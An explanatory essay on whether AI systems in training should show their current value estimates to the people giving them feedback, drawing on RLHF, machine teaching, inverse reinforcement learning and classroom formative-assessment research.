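# Should AI systems show their current value estimates to the people giving them feedback?

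## What a value estimate is and what it means to show it

Many AI systems learn what people want from feedback. People rate a system's outputs, choose between them, correct them, or demonstrate the task. Throughout training, the system has a provisional guess about what people want, called its value estimate. Depending on the method, this estimate is a reward function (a rule that gives every action or output a number), a score for each output, or a set of probabilities over the preferences a person might have. The people giving feedback usually don't see the estimate. If they did, they might aim their feedback at its mistakes, but they might also start agreeing with it.

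Suppose a company pays a labeller to judge a chatbot's answers. The labeller's screen shows the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and two poems, A and B. This exercise comes from Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models with human feedback. The company also has a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an output, fitted to thousands of earlier choices. The reward model has already scored both poems, and the scores imply an 88% chance that the labeller will choose A. The labeller prefers B and clicks on it. That click changes the reward model far more than a click on A would have, but nothing on the screen indicates this.

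### How choices become scores

The method in this example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Any errors in how the reward model represents people's preferences can therefore carry over to the chatbot.

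An estimate exists while the labellers are still at work, because developers seldom collect preferences all at once. According to Lambert, labelling companies deliver the data in weekly batches. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. From the second batch on, a reward model trained on the earlier batches can score every pair a labeller opens.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A depend only on the difference between the two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

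$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If poem A scores 3.1 and poem B scores 1.1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a labeller learns very little from a display that shows only "3.1" beside a poem, whereas "88% likely to win" has a definite meaning.

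The developer fits the scores by minimising a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) sets out. In this example, the loss is 0.13 for a click on A and 2.13 for a click on B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each click moves the scores. It equals one minus the probability of the chosen answer, which is 0.12 for A and 0.88 for B, so the unexpected click on B pulls on the score difference about seven times as hard as the expected click on A.

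Feedback that changes the value estimate a lot may still make it worse, because the labeller may have made a mistake. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that Christiano and colleagues, in the 2017 paper on which modern RLHF builds, assumed that one simulated label in ten was wrong. The informativeness of a piece of feedback is therefore how far it moves the estimate *towards what the person wants*.

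Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. Metz and colleagues also fit reward models to ratings (a number from 1 to 10 for a single piece of behaviour), demonstrations (an example of the wanted behaviour) and corrections (an improved version of something the system did badly). For corrections, they reuse the Bradley-Terry formula, counting the improved version as preferred to the original.

### How a demonstration changes a belief

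When a system learns from demonstrations, its value estimate is often a belief that assigns a probability to each preference the person might have. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) studies a learner that learns to sort objects into bins by a rule only the human teacher knows. The reward is $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists features of putting the object at location $s$ into a bin by action $a$, such as the distance to the bin or whether the shapes match, and $\theta$ holds the weight the person gives each feature. The learner has only a belief $b(\theta)$ about these weights.

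To learn from what the teacher does, the learner needs a model of how people act. Huang and colleagues assume that people mostly take good actions and sometimes worse ones:

$$p(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)}$$

$Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward to be had by taking action $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, if $\theta$ were the true weights. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. After each demonstration Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

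$$b'(\theta) \propto p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

As an invented example, suppose there are three bins and two candidate rules, "nearest bin" with a probability of 80% and "matching shape" with 20%. Each rule gives a 90% chance to the bin it favours and 5% to each of the others. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3, and puts it in bin 3. The shape rule now has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the distance rule 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the probability of the shape rule rises from 20% to 82%. If the teacher had picked an object for which both rules favour the same bin, a correct demonstration would have left the probabilities unchanged. A teacher who cannot see the probabilities has no particular reason to choose the object that would change them.

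### Forms of display

A display is any way of showing the value estimate to the person giving feedback. The simplest displays are the reward model's score for each output and its predicted choice. In the sorting task, Huang and colleagues displayed the learner's prediction of the teacher's next action. Once the teacher has selected an object, the learner averages over its belief to find the bin the teacher will most probably use, then moves or looks towards it. For the object above, before the demonstration, the prediction would be bin 1, with a probability of 73%. They also showed the learner's confidence by making the speed of the movement proportional to the probability, so here the robot would turn at 73% of full speed.

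A learner can also show sample behaviour by doing the task as it currently would. This is easy to understand, but the teacher has to stop teaching and watch. Another option is to display a written summary of the system's estimate of what the person wants. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a paper on answers to search queries, uses something close to this. Its interface shows the query and the candidate answers alongside an analysis of the searcher's intent, written by the model being trained. The analysis covers what one searcher wants rather than everything the model has learned about good answers, so it shows only part of the value estimate.

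In some experiments, the numbers shown to labellers are computed from the task's true reward function rather than estimated. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, had five volunteers compare animations with each one's total reward printed above it, to use as a tiebreaker when they were unsure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also showed people quantities computed from the true reward function. Such experiments can show how people respond to a number, but the numbers from a partly trained reward model would often be wrong.

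### When the display appears, and whose values it estimates

The effect of showing an estimate depends on when it appears. If people see it before giving their judgement, they can use it to decide what to say, but it can also pull their judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If they see it afterwards, the system already has a blind label, meaning one given without seeing the estimate, and the display can only influence what they do next, unless the interface lets them change their answer.

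Huang and colleagues' online experiment falls between the two. Participants clicked on an object, the learner moved to the bin it predicted, and then the software put the object in the correct bin. The display could affect which object participants picked next or when they stopped, but it could not affect the answer, because they never chose the bin. The experiment therefore cleanly tests whether a display helps people teach, but it can't test whether they give in to the learner's guess.

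It also matters whose preferences the system is estimating. When one person teaches a household robot how to organise their own kitchen, the estimate is about that person, and a wrong prediction is simply the robot's mistake. This is less clear when a crowd of labellers trains a shared chatbot. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, when choosing labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, tended to turn away candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Labellers chosen this way are partly judging by somebody else's taste. If the system shows one of them "88% likely to prefer A", the figure summarises what other labellers have chosen, or what the company wants. A labeller who prefers B then has to work out whether the model is wrong or whether they have misunderstood the task, and with their employment at stake, they may well decide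 that they have misunderstood.

### The classroom comparison

Formative assessment means checking what pupils understand during a lesson and using the result to adjust the teaching. For example, if a teacher asks for one half plus one third and several pupils write two fifths, the teacher can tell that they added the numerators and added the denominators. The teacher can then choose a next example that makes the mistake obvious, such as one half plus one half, for which the same rule gives two quarters. An end-of-year exam might reveal the same error, but too late for the teacher to do anything about it.

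AI training resembles the sorting example in that a teacher who sees what the learner believes can choose what to show it next. Huang and colleagues drew on this comparison directly. Human pupils look confused, nod along or fidget, and a teacher notices these signals without stopping the lesson, while a robot watching a demonstration typically gives no sign of what it has learned.

Labelling the goldfish poems differs from teaching arithmetic, though, because the labeller's preference is itself the thing to be learned. The answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the teacher, who won't start to believe it is two fifths because half the class wrote that down. A labeller's preference may be faint, or still forming as they read, and a confident prediction could shift it. So even a large effect size in classrooms (the gain from a method, measured in standard deviations) would not automatically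 carry over to preference labelling. It carries over best where the labeller has a firm answer before the display appears.

Showing the estimate might help in several ways that are easy to confuse. It might help the person give examples or judgements that teach the system more. It might also give them a more accurate picture of what the system can do, so that they neither trust it with jobs it cannot do nor supervise it too closely on jobs it can. And it may help them decide when to stop, either because the system has learned the task or because it never will. A display can provide one of these benefits without another. When Huang and colleagues gave the learner no way to represent shape, it could not learn the shape rule. Seeing its predictions gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it could do with that rule, but the learner did not get any better at sorting. The display would have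 looked like a failure if the experiment had measured only the learner's final accuracy.

### What labellers see now

Most published interfaces for collecting preferences show the task and the outputs but not the value estimate. Lambert's book reproduces the interface from Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which the labeller talks with the model, picks between two answers, and can add notes or rate the conversation. Other interfaces in Lambert's book offer a thumbs-up button or a choice among several generated images. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces, including Anthropic's and InstructGPT's, and doesn't describe any of them as showing the reward model's estimate. The closest to doing so is a tool for comparing groups of robot behaviours, which marks the labeller's earlier preferences and suggests what to compare next.

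Recent research datasets follow the same pattern. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), the annotators, who were the paper's own authors, read the task and two responses, wrote a criterion, and marked A better, B better or equivalent. In *OSReward* (2026), a test set for reward models that judge computer-using agents, three people independently labelled each agent's run. They replayed it step by step, chose a verdict and wrote their reasons.

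There are exceptions, and the technical obstacle is small. Labelbox's *How to generate data for model comparison and RLHF* advertises a preference editor that can import model predictions. In *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers against a reference, annotators saw provisional labels before judging the main dataset but labelled the harder one without them. The labels marked whether answers were correct rather than recording preferences.

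The largest AI companies publish little about what their labellers see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their flagship models. On the 12 indicators about how companies acquire data, one of which covers the instructions they give to the people producing it, the average was 31%; Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, lists sources of human-generated data, instructions and labour practices as "Not disclosed". Anthropic names "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources of training data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 system card, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, has a single sentence on training data, which mentions "human trainers".

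Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the effect of small interface changes is "not well-studied". Blind labelling is probably still the norm, judging by the interfaces that are public, but a company could be showing its labellers a predicted winner without anyone outside knowing. Even a company with a perfect score on the transparency index could be doing this, because none of the 100 indicators covers what labellers see on their screens.

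## Why knowing what the learner believes can improve teaching

People who give feedback without seeing the value estimate have to guess which of its mistakes to address. A small invented case shows numerically how much guessing can hinder teaching. A learner is considering three rules for sorting objects. It gives the true rule a probability of 0.1, wrong rule A 0.7 and wrong rule B 0.2. The teacher has two examples available. In the first, only rule A puts the object in the wrong bin, so the example rules out A. The second rules out B in the same way.

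The first example leaves only the true rule and B, which raises the probability of the true rule to 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The second leaves the true rule and A, which raises it only to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A teacher who can see the learner's belief shows the first example, while one who can't picks at random and raises the probability to 0.23 on average. More generally, an example that removes wrong rules with total probability $m$ raises the probability of the true rule from $p$ to $p/(1-m)$, so the best example is the one with the largest $m$.

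The advantage disappears once the teacher has shown both examples, because the learner is then certain of the truth, whichever came first. Seeing the belief therefore matters most when examples are hard to provide, or when there are far more wrong rules than anyone will give examples for. If A and B had been equally probable, seeing the belief wouldn't have helped at all. A teacher who instead relies on a firm assumption that learners usually wrongly believe B will show the second example and leave the learner at 0.125, which is worse than choosing an example at random.

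### Machine teaching

Machine teaching, also called algorithmic teaching, is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner who doesn't. Suppose parcels come in 1,000 sizes and the learner has to find the size at which they start going into the large bin. The teacher needs to show only two examples, the largest parcel that goes into the small bin and the smallest that goes into the large one. A learner shown random parcels would typically need hundreds to find the same size. Theorists call the smallest sufficient number of examples the teaching dimension.

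The parcel teacher can prepare both examples in advance, knowing nothing about the learner. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher who picks one example at a time for a learner that adjusts its weights a little after each. Write $w_t$ for the learner's current weights, $w^*$ for the right ones, $\eta$ for the size of the learner's steps and $g$ for the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the push that an example gives. The squared distance to the right weights after one example is

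$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\langle w_t-w^*,\, g\rangle$$

Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$ the difficulty of the example and the last inner product its usefulness, meaning how far the push points towards the right weights. The teacher picks the example that makes the total smallest. With a single weight that is 3 too high and $\eta = 0.5$, an example with a gradient of 6 removes the error. An example with a gradient of 12 overshoots and leaves the weight 3 too low, so the more surprising example doesn't reduce the size of the error. The teacher needs to know $w_t$ to tell which example is better.

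Liu and colleagues proved that a learner taught by an "omniscient" teacher, who knows its weights, step size and learning algorithm, converges at least as fast as one given random examples, provided that getting closer to the right weights always reduces the teaching still needed. They also proved that the learner can get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the right weights after a number of examples proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. At that rate, cutting the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes as many examples as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001. This second result requires a suitable loss function and a teacher who can construct any example up to a certain size, or at least rescale examples from a sufficiently varied pool.

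People giving feedback to a real system will never see its weights, so their position is closer to that of the paper's less informed teachers. One of them, the "surrogate" teacher, sees only the learner's output for each example, which is roughly what a display of scores would provide. Another, the "imitation" teacher, builds its own copy of the learner by watching those outputs. In a test on classifying handwritten digits, the imitation teacher sped up learning almost as much as the omniscient teacher did. The surrogate teacher helped in most tests but did poorly with one type of classifier, the support vector machine. Outputs alone can evidently be enough to speed up learning, at least when the teacher is a program that can score every candidate example before choosing one. A follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), proved that a teacher who interacts with the learner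 without knowing its inner workings can still beat random examples under suitable conditions.

In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) extended this work to demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour, as the sorting robot did in the previous section. For an omniscient teacher, they again proved that a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is enough to bring the learner's total reward within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's. The proof assumes that the learner's reward function changes smoothly with its weights and can represent something close to what the teacher wants. It also assumes the teacher knows the weights to aim for and always has a demonstration that moves the learner's weights in nearly the right direction.

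Their more practical teacher doesn't know how the learner updates and has to test the learner. After every five demonstrations in a driving simulator, it had the learner drive five times from each starting point. It then demonstrated the stretch of road where the learner's reward differed most from the teacher's. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and most of the demonstrations covered grass, pedestrians and a carpool lane, which were new to it. The learner's weights approached the right ones much faster than with random demonstrations.

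This strategy failed when the learner could not represent the rule. In a second version of the task, the reserved lane was desirable unless police were present, but the learner could only add up separate scores for "reserved lane" and "police". The teacher kept demonstrating the lane with police because the learner kept getting it wrong. The learner made no progress there and drove worse overall than one taught at random. The problem disappeared when Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a more flexible reward function. A person shown the learner's errors could make the same mistake as the teacher, because the display would show where the learner is wrong but not whether more teaching would help.

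### Knowing how a learner works and watching it learn

Most of these results compare an informed teacher with one who picks at random. Random teaching is a weak baseline for judging a display, because a person without a display can still plan. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) more fairly compared the best teacher who watches the learner with the best teacher who knows only the learner's starting point.

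The learner in *Iterative Machine Teaching* follows a fixed rule. A teacher who knows the rule and the starting weights can calculate the learner's state after every example, and so will choose the same examples without observing the learner. The speed-up comes entirely from knowing how the learner works. The three-rule learner is similar. If the teacher knows that it starts at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and nobody else is teaching it, the teacher can calculate every later belief with Bayes' rule, so a display would be useful only once, at the beginning.

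Chen and colleagues then studied when watching helps, using a learner that always holds one hypothesis that fits all the examples so far and moves to another when a new example contradicts it. They proved that if the learner's ranking of hypotheses doesn't depend on the one it currently holds, watching doesn't reduce the number of examples the best teacher needs in the worst case. Watching can help only if the learner prefers hypotheses close to its current one and sometimes ranks several equally, so that the teacher can't predict which of them it will move to.

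When both conditions hold, the gain can be very large. In one of their tasks, the learner has to find one or two hidden rectangles on a grid, and the teacher reveals cells that are inside or outside them. The learner prefers to keep the number of rectangles it already has and move as few edges as possible. Suppose it starts with two rectangles when there is only one. A teacher who can't watch the learner may have to reveal every wrongly included cell before the learner gives up the extra rectangle. A teacher who can watch needs to reveal far fewer cells, and the ratio between the two numbers of cells grows at least in proportion to $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of cells in the learner's initial rectangles.

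Chen and colleagues also tried this with 200 people as the learners and a program as the teacher. The program that watched needed significantly fewer examples to teach people than random choice or a standard method that planned without using the learner's current guess. Nearly all of its advantage over the standard method came when people started with two rectangles and had to end with one. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of watching, though, because the watching program also had a better model of how people revise their guesses. The study left out the planning method that shared this model because such a plan breaks down when a learner does something unexpected.

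Some evidence suggests that planning demonstrations ahead of time isn't enough. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) reports that, in earlier work, the leading method for choosing all demonstrations in advance did no better than random choice in the environment it used.

A reward model's estimates could in principle be calculated from its training, but no labeller could do this, because the calculation involves millions of weights and thousands of other people's choices. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) notes that Kamalaruban and colleagues' guarantee requires exact knowledge of the learner's update rule. Hardly anyone who gives feedback has that knowledge. A display gives them the result of the calculation, so it can help them a lot even where it wouldn't help an ideal teacher, who could do the calculation unaided.

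### When the best demonstration is not the best performance

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that doing the task well is often a poor way to teach it. The paper models teaching as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules require neither.

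In the example, a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 represents the human's preferences. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Someone just doing the task makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no information about $\theta$ infers that the human prefers staples, probably by a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items, and the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone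 just doing the task would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The right demonstration also depends on what the robot already believes, even when the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose the robot had known from the start that $\theta$ was between 0.45 and 0.55. Seeing two staples would then lower its average estimate only to 0.475. At that value, 90 staples are worth 47.25 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot would still make 50 of each. Since the demonstration wouldn't change what the robot makes, the human should make the two staples instead.

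Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this dependence in general. Every such game has an optimal pair of strategies that depend only on the current state of the world, the robot's belief and the human's preferences. The human therefore benefits from knowing the robot's belief, which is what a display would show. But a display would be redundant in the game, because the theory assumes that the human already knows the belief. Both players know the robot's starting belief and see every action, so a perfectly rational human could work out the current belief from those.

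They also ran a simulation in which a robot learned which parts of a grid were rewarding. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstration visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot earned more reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimates were closer to the truth. The simulated teacher planned one demonstration from a general model of how the robot learns, without watching the robot's belief change. The experiment therefore supports demonstrating to teach over simply performing the task well, but it didn't directly test whether displaying the robot's estimates helps.

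### How well people do without a display

People already act differently when they are teaching than when they are only doing a task. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people recruited online moved across a grid to one of three goals. Half were told only to get there, and half were told to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than the others did. People who were showing took that route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

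The second experiment used coloured tiles, and stepping on a tile was either safe or penalised, depending on its colour. People who were doing the task walked efficiently to the end. People who were showing it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group, but earned just as many points. When Ho and colleagues fed both sets of paths to a standard learning algorithm, it inferred the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing the task, even though it treated every path as if the person were just doing the task.

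The participants never saw what their partner had understood. They taught as if the learner knew nothing, and in this case that assumption fit well. It would fit less well for a system halfway through training, which may already be right about two colours and confidently wrong about the third.

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when teachers have the wrong picture of the learner. They told 20 people that a machine lit up when blocks B and E, out of five blocks, were both on top. Each teacher then made up examples for someone who had never seen the machine. On average, teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. Ten learners saw each teacher's examples (200 learners in all) and then predicted what each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would do. Only half made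 at most one mistake.

The teachers had chosen sensible examples for learners who considered fewer rules than the real ones did. A computer model of a learner identified the right rule from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples when it considered only 30 simple rules, but from only five when it considered 120. Some of the human learners were considering rules that weren't on either list, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to spell an English word. Aboody and colleagues then showed the same examples to 200 new learners who had first seen two similar machines that ran on combinations of blocks. The share who could explain the rule rose from 52% to 75%.

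This is the strongest evidence here that a display could help, but it is indirect. Aboody and colleagues improved the result by changing what the learners believed, and did not try showing those beliefs to the teachers. Their findings also suggest which displays would fail. A list of probabilities for the rules a designer had thought of would have left out the English words. A display of the learner's predictions for particular combinations would have shown the teacher that something was wrong, even if the teacher couldn't tell what.

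Other research suggests that people can follow a learner's beliefs when they have information about them. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that people take a learner's background knowledge into account when choosing examples, and adjust their choices when the learner gives feedback. *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023), a brain-imaging study, found that activity in areas that process social information tracked how strongly learners believed the correct answer. But following a learner's beliefs takes effort, and *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* describes simpler rules of thumb as the less demanding alternative. Being able to ask questions doesn't remove the difficulty. In an earlier study cited by Aboody and colleagues, college students tutored pupils aged about 14 on blood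 circulation for up to two hours. Questions were encouraged, but the tutors still tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew.

People have even less to go on when the learner is a machine. Teachers of children can reason from their own childhoods, which might work tolerably well in a classroom. That approach gives little help with a reward model, because people have no experience of being one and its mistakes may be ones that no person would think of.

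### Where the benefit runs out

All these gains occur because a teacher who knows what the learner believes makes different choices, so the gains disappear if the teacher has nothing to choose.

The teacher doesn't have to choose the questions if the learner does, an approach called active learning. The three-rule learner can use its own probabilities to compare questions without knowing which rule is true. A question about the case where A disagrees with the other two rules splits the probability 0.7 to 0.3, and the answer provides 0.88 bits of information on average. A question about the case where B disagrees with the other two splits it 0.2 to 0.8 and provides 0.72 bits. The learner therefore chooses the first question, as the informed teacher would have, and the teacher only has to answer it correctly.

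A learner that asks its own questions can be slower than a well-taught one. To find the cut-off among 1,000 parcel sizes, it would need about ten questions, halving the range each time, whereas a teacher needs only two examples and can choose them without a display of the learner's beliefs. A display can still help by showing the teacher when the learner assigns a high probability to a wrong rule. If that probability is 0.999, a question that would expose the error has an expected information gain of only about 0.01 bits, so the learner will probably ask about something else. A teacher who saw the 0.999 could step in, provided that the interface allowed teachers to volunteer examples. The learner's questions also reveal some of what it has understood, as later experiments with ratings and comparisons illustrate.

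A fixed comparison leaves the labeller even less room to use the estimate. The labeller with the two goldfish poems prefers B, so the honest answer is B whether the reward model gives A an 88% or a 12% chance of being preferred. The size of the resulting update depends on the estimate, but the labeller can't change that size without answering dishonestly, because the software has already chosen the pair and the labeller's taste determines the answer. The same is true of an honest rating of a single output.

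A display can then help only by reducing mistakes or saving effort. A surprising prediction might prompt a labeller to reread the poems, for example, and saved effort lets the labeller get through more pairs or spend longer on the difficult ones. When the model gives each poem in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, a label that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information. Halving the error rate raises this to 0.71 bits, about a third more. Removing every error would raise it to 1 bit, so even a perfect display could not double the value of such a label. Choosing better examples has no comparable limit, since the advantage of the watching teacher in the rectangle task keeps growing with the size of the problem.

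If this argument is right, displays should help demonstrations and corrections more than comparisons of fixed pairs. Someone giving a demonstration can choose the situation and often how to handle it, and someone making a correction can at least choose which fault to fix and how thoroughly. Displays would help comparisons more if labellers could pick their own pairs, and would help demonstrations less if the software assigned every situation and there was only one good way to act in it. Huang and colleagues' sorting task, which they ran with both simulated and human teachers, is close to the best case for displays because the teacher picks every object.

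An experiment could test this prediction by showing the same display to two groups of teachers, letting one group choose its examples and assigning examples to the other. If the teachers with assigned examples improved as much as those who chose their own, the prediction would be wrong, and the benefit would have to come from something other than choice, such as closer attention or fewer slips.

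## What classroom formative assessment achieves and how it fails

School teachers usually decide what to explain next, so if displays help people who can choose their examples, they should help in classrooms. Researchers have been testing this since the 1970s. Their estimates of what pupils gain from formative assessment have fallen from 0.70 standard deviations in 1986 to between 0.16 and 0.25 in recent reviews. Even the smaller figures probably overstate how much a display alone could help, because many of the programmes also changed the feedback pupils received.

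If test scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.70 would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 76th percentile of pupils in ordinary lessons. An effect size of 0.25 would lift the same pupil to the 60th percentile, and 0.16 to the 56th. In a class of 30, the pupil would overtake about eight classmates at 0.70, three at 0.25 and two at 0.16.

### How the estimates fell

*Effects of Systematic Formative Evaluation* (Fuchs and Fuchs, 1986) reports the highest average effect, 0.70, based on 96 effect sizes from 21 controlled studies. Teachers in these studies assessed their pupils between two and five times a week. *The effectiveness of formative assessment for enhancing reading achievement in K-12 classrooms* (Xuan and colleagues, 2022) notes that 83% of the pupils had special educational needs. Fuchs and Fuchs rated 77 of the 96 effect sizes as only fair or poor in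 quality.

Formative assessment became famous through two publications from 1998. Black and Wiliam (1998), in *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, reviewed about 250 sources but declined to average the results because the studies differed too much for an average to be meaningful. Their shorter version for teachers and policymakers, *Inside the Black Box*, put typical effects "between 0.4 and 0.7". People later quoted this range as if it were a pooled result. Briggs, Ruiz-Primo and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-Analytic Methodology and Conclusions about the Efficacy of Formative Assessment*, traced the range and found that it relies heavily on Fuchs and Fuchs, so it rests largely on the same evidence as their 0.70.

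In 2011, Kingston and Nash tried to replace the range of 0.4 to 0.7 with an average. Of more than 300 studies, they could use only 13, which gave 42 effect sizes with a mean of 0.20. Their critics agreed that the range was too high but didn't trust 0.20 either. Briggs and colleagues objected that Kingston and Nash had kept only studies that used the word "formative" or the phrase "assessment for learning", although "formative assessment" and "assessment for learning" weren't widely used before the late 1990s. The search also missed at least two studies that met the criteria. One had an effect of 0.88, and the other had effects of 0.63 in maths and −0.06 in biology.

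McMillan, Venable and Varier (2013), in *Studies of the Effect of Formative Assessment on Student Achievement*, were more worried about the studies Kingston and Nash had included. Half of the 42 effect sizes came from a single report, which compared classes without assigning them at random and didn't record which methods the teachers had used. Paul Black also noticed that Kingston and Nash had miscoded eight science studies as reading. Correcting this in their *Erratum* (2015) left English with only four effect sizes, averaging 0.32, while the overall figure stayed at about 0.20.

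Larger reviews have since found similar effects. Xuan and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 for reading across 48 studies and 116,051 pupils. *The impact of formative assessment on K-12 learning* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) combined 258 effect sizes from 118 studies in all subjects and found an average of 0.25, or 0.22 for studies in the United States. Dudley's Oxford master's thesis, *To what extent are formative assessment strategies used in schools* (2023), found 0.31 across 38 studies, which fell to 0.16 after correcting for publication bias.

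### Why they fell

Publication bias, where studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, distorts small studies most. With 25 pupils in each of two groups, an effect size has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant gains, every published study of this size will report at least that much, however small the true effect is. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the threshold is about 0.09.

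Dudley used a correction called trim and fill, which assumes that small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect. If there are many small studies with large effects and few with small or negative ones, the method adds imaginary studies to even out the scatter, then recalculates the average. This can overcorrect, because some small programmes may actually work better. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a small programme is easier to run well and that researchers may recruit unusually motivated teachers for it.

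In Xuan and colleagues' review, studies with up to 250 pupils found an average effect of 0.45, while larger ones averaged 0.13. Two very large studies, with over 35,000 pupils between them, found negative effects on reading. The review's overall average of 0.19 comes from a method that gives small studies a fair amount of influence. A method that weights studies almost entirely by their precision gives 0.07. That method assumes every study measured the same underlying effect, which is clearly wrong here, but the gap shows how much the 0.19 average depends on the smaller studies.

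Another cause is the choice of final test. If pupils answer a certain kind of question every week and the final test contains the same kind, part of their gain comes only from practising it. Briggs and colleagues note that effects tend to be larger when the final test stays close to what the programme taught. Results also depend on whether the analysis adjusts for earlier scores. In one randomised trial with six pairs of teachers, the average effect was −0.32 before adjusting for what pupils already knew and −0.14 afterwards.

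The pupils' special needs probably explain less of the large average effect in the 1986 review than critics assume. Some of the studies included pupils without disabilities, and the average effect for those pupils was 0.63, not significantly different from the 0.73 for pupils with disabilities. Weak study designs and selective publication seem more likely to explain the large effect.

An average of about 0.2 is a reasonable guess for a typical programme, though the true figure could easily be lower. *A Systematic Review of Meta-Analyses on the Impact of Formative Assessment* (Sortwell, Trimble and colleagues, 2024) rated the certainty of the evidence as very low in nine of 13 meta-analyses, low in three and moderate in one. The problem extends beyond formative assessment. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025)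 examined 247 reviews of school programmes and found that few used the statistical methods that specialists recommend.

### Information for the teacher and information for the pupil

When pupils add one half and one third, their teacher can see from the written answers how they are thinking, and the teacher's comments then show them what they got wrong. A formative assessment programme may improve the flow of information to the teacher or to the pupils, and most improve both. Showing people an AI system's value estimate corresponds only to the flow to the teacher, because the system receives its demonstrations or labels whether or not anyone can see the estimate.

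Some of the most impressive classroom results have little to do with what the teacher sees. Black and Wiliam describe an experiment by Frederiksen and White in 12 science classes of 30 pupils. Half of each class spent some periods discussing the course in general, while the other half spent that time assessing their own and each other's work. Among pupils with weak basic skills, those who did the assessing scored more than three standard deviations higher on their projects than those who didn't. They had learned what good work looked like, and showing a teacher more information wouldn't produce that benefit.

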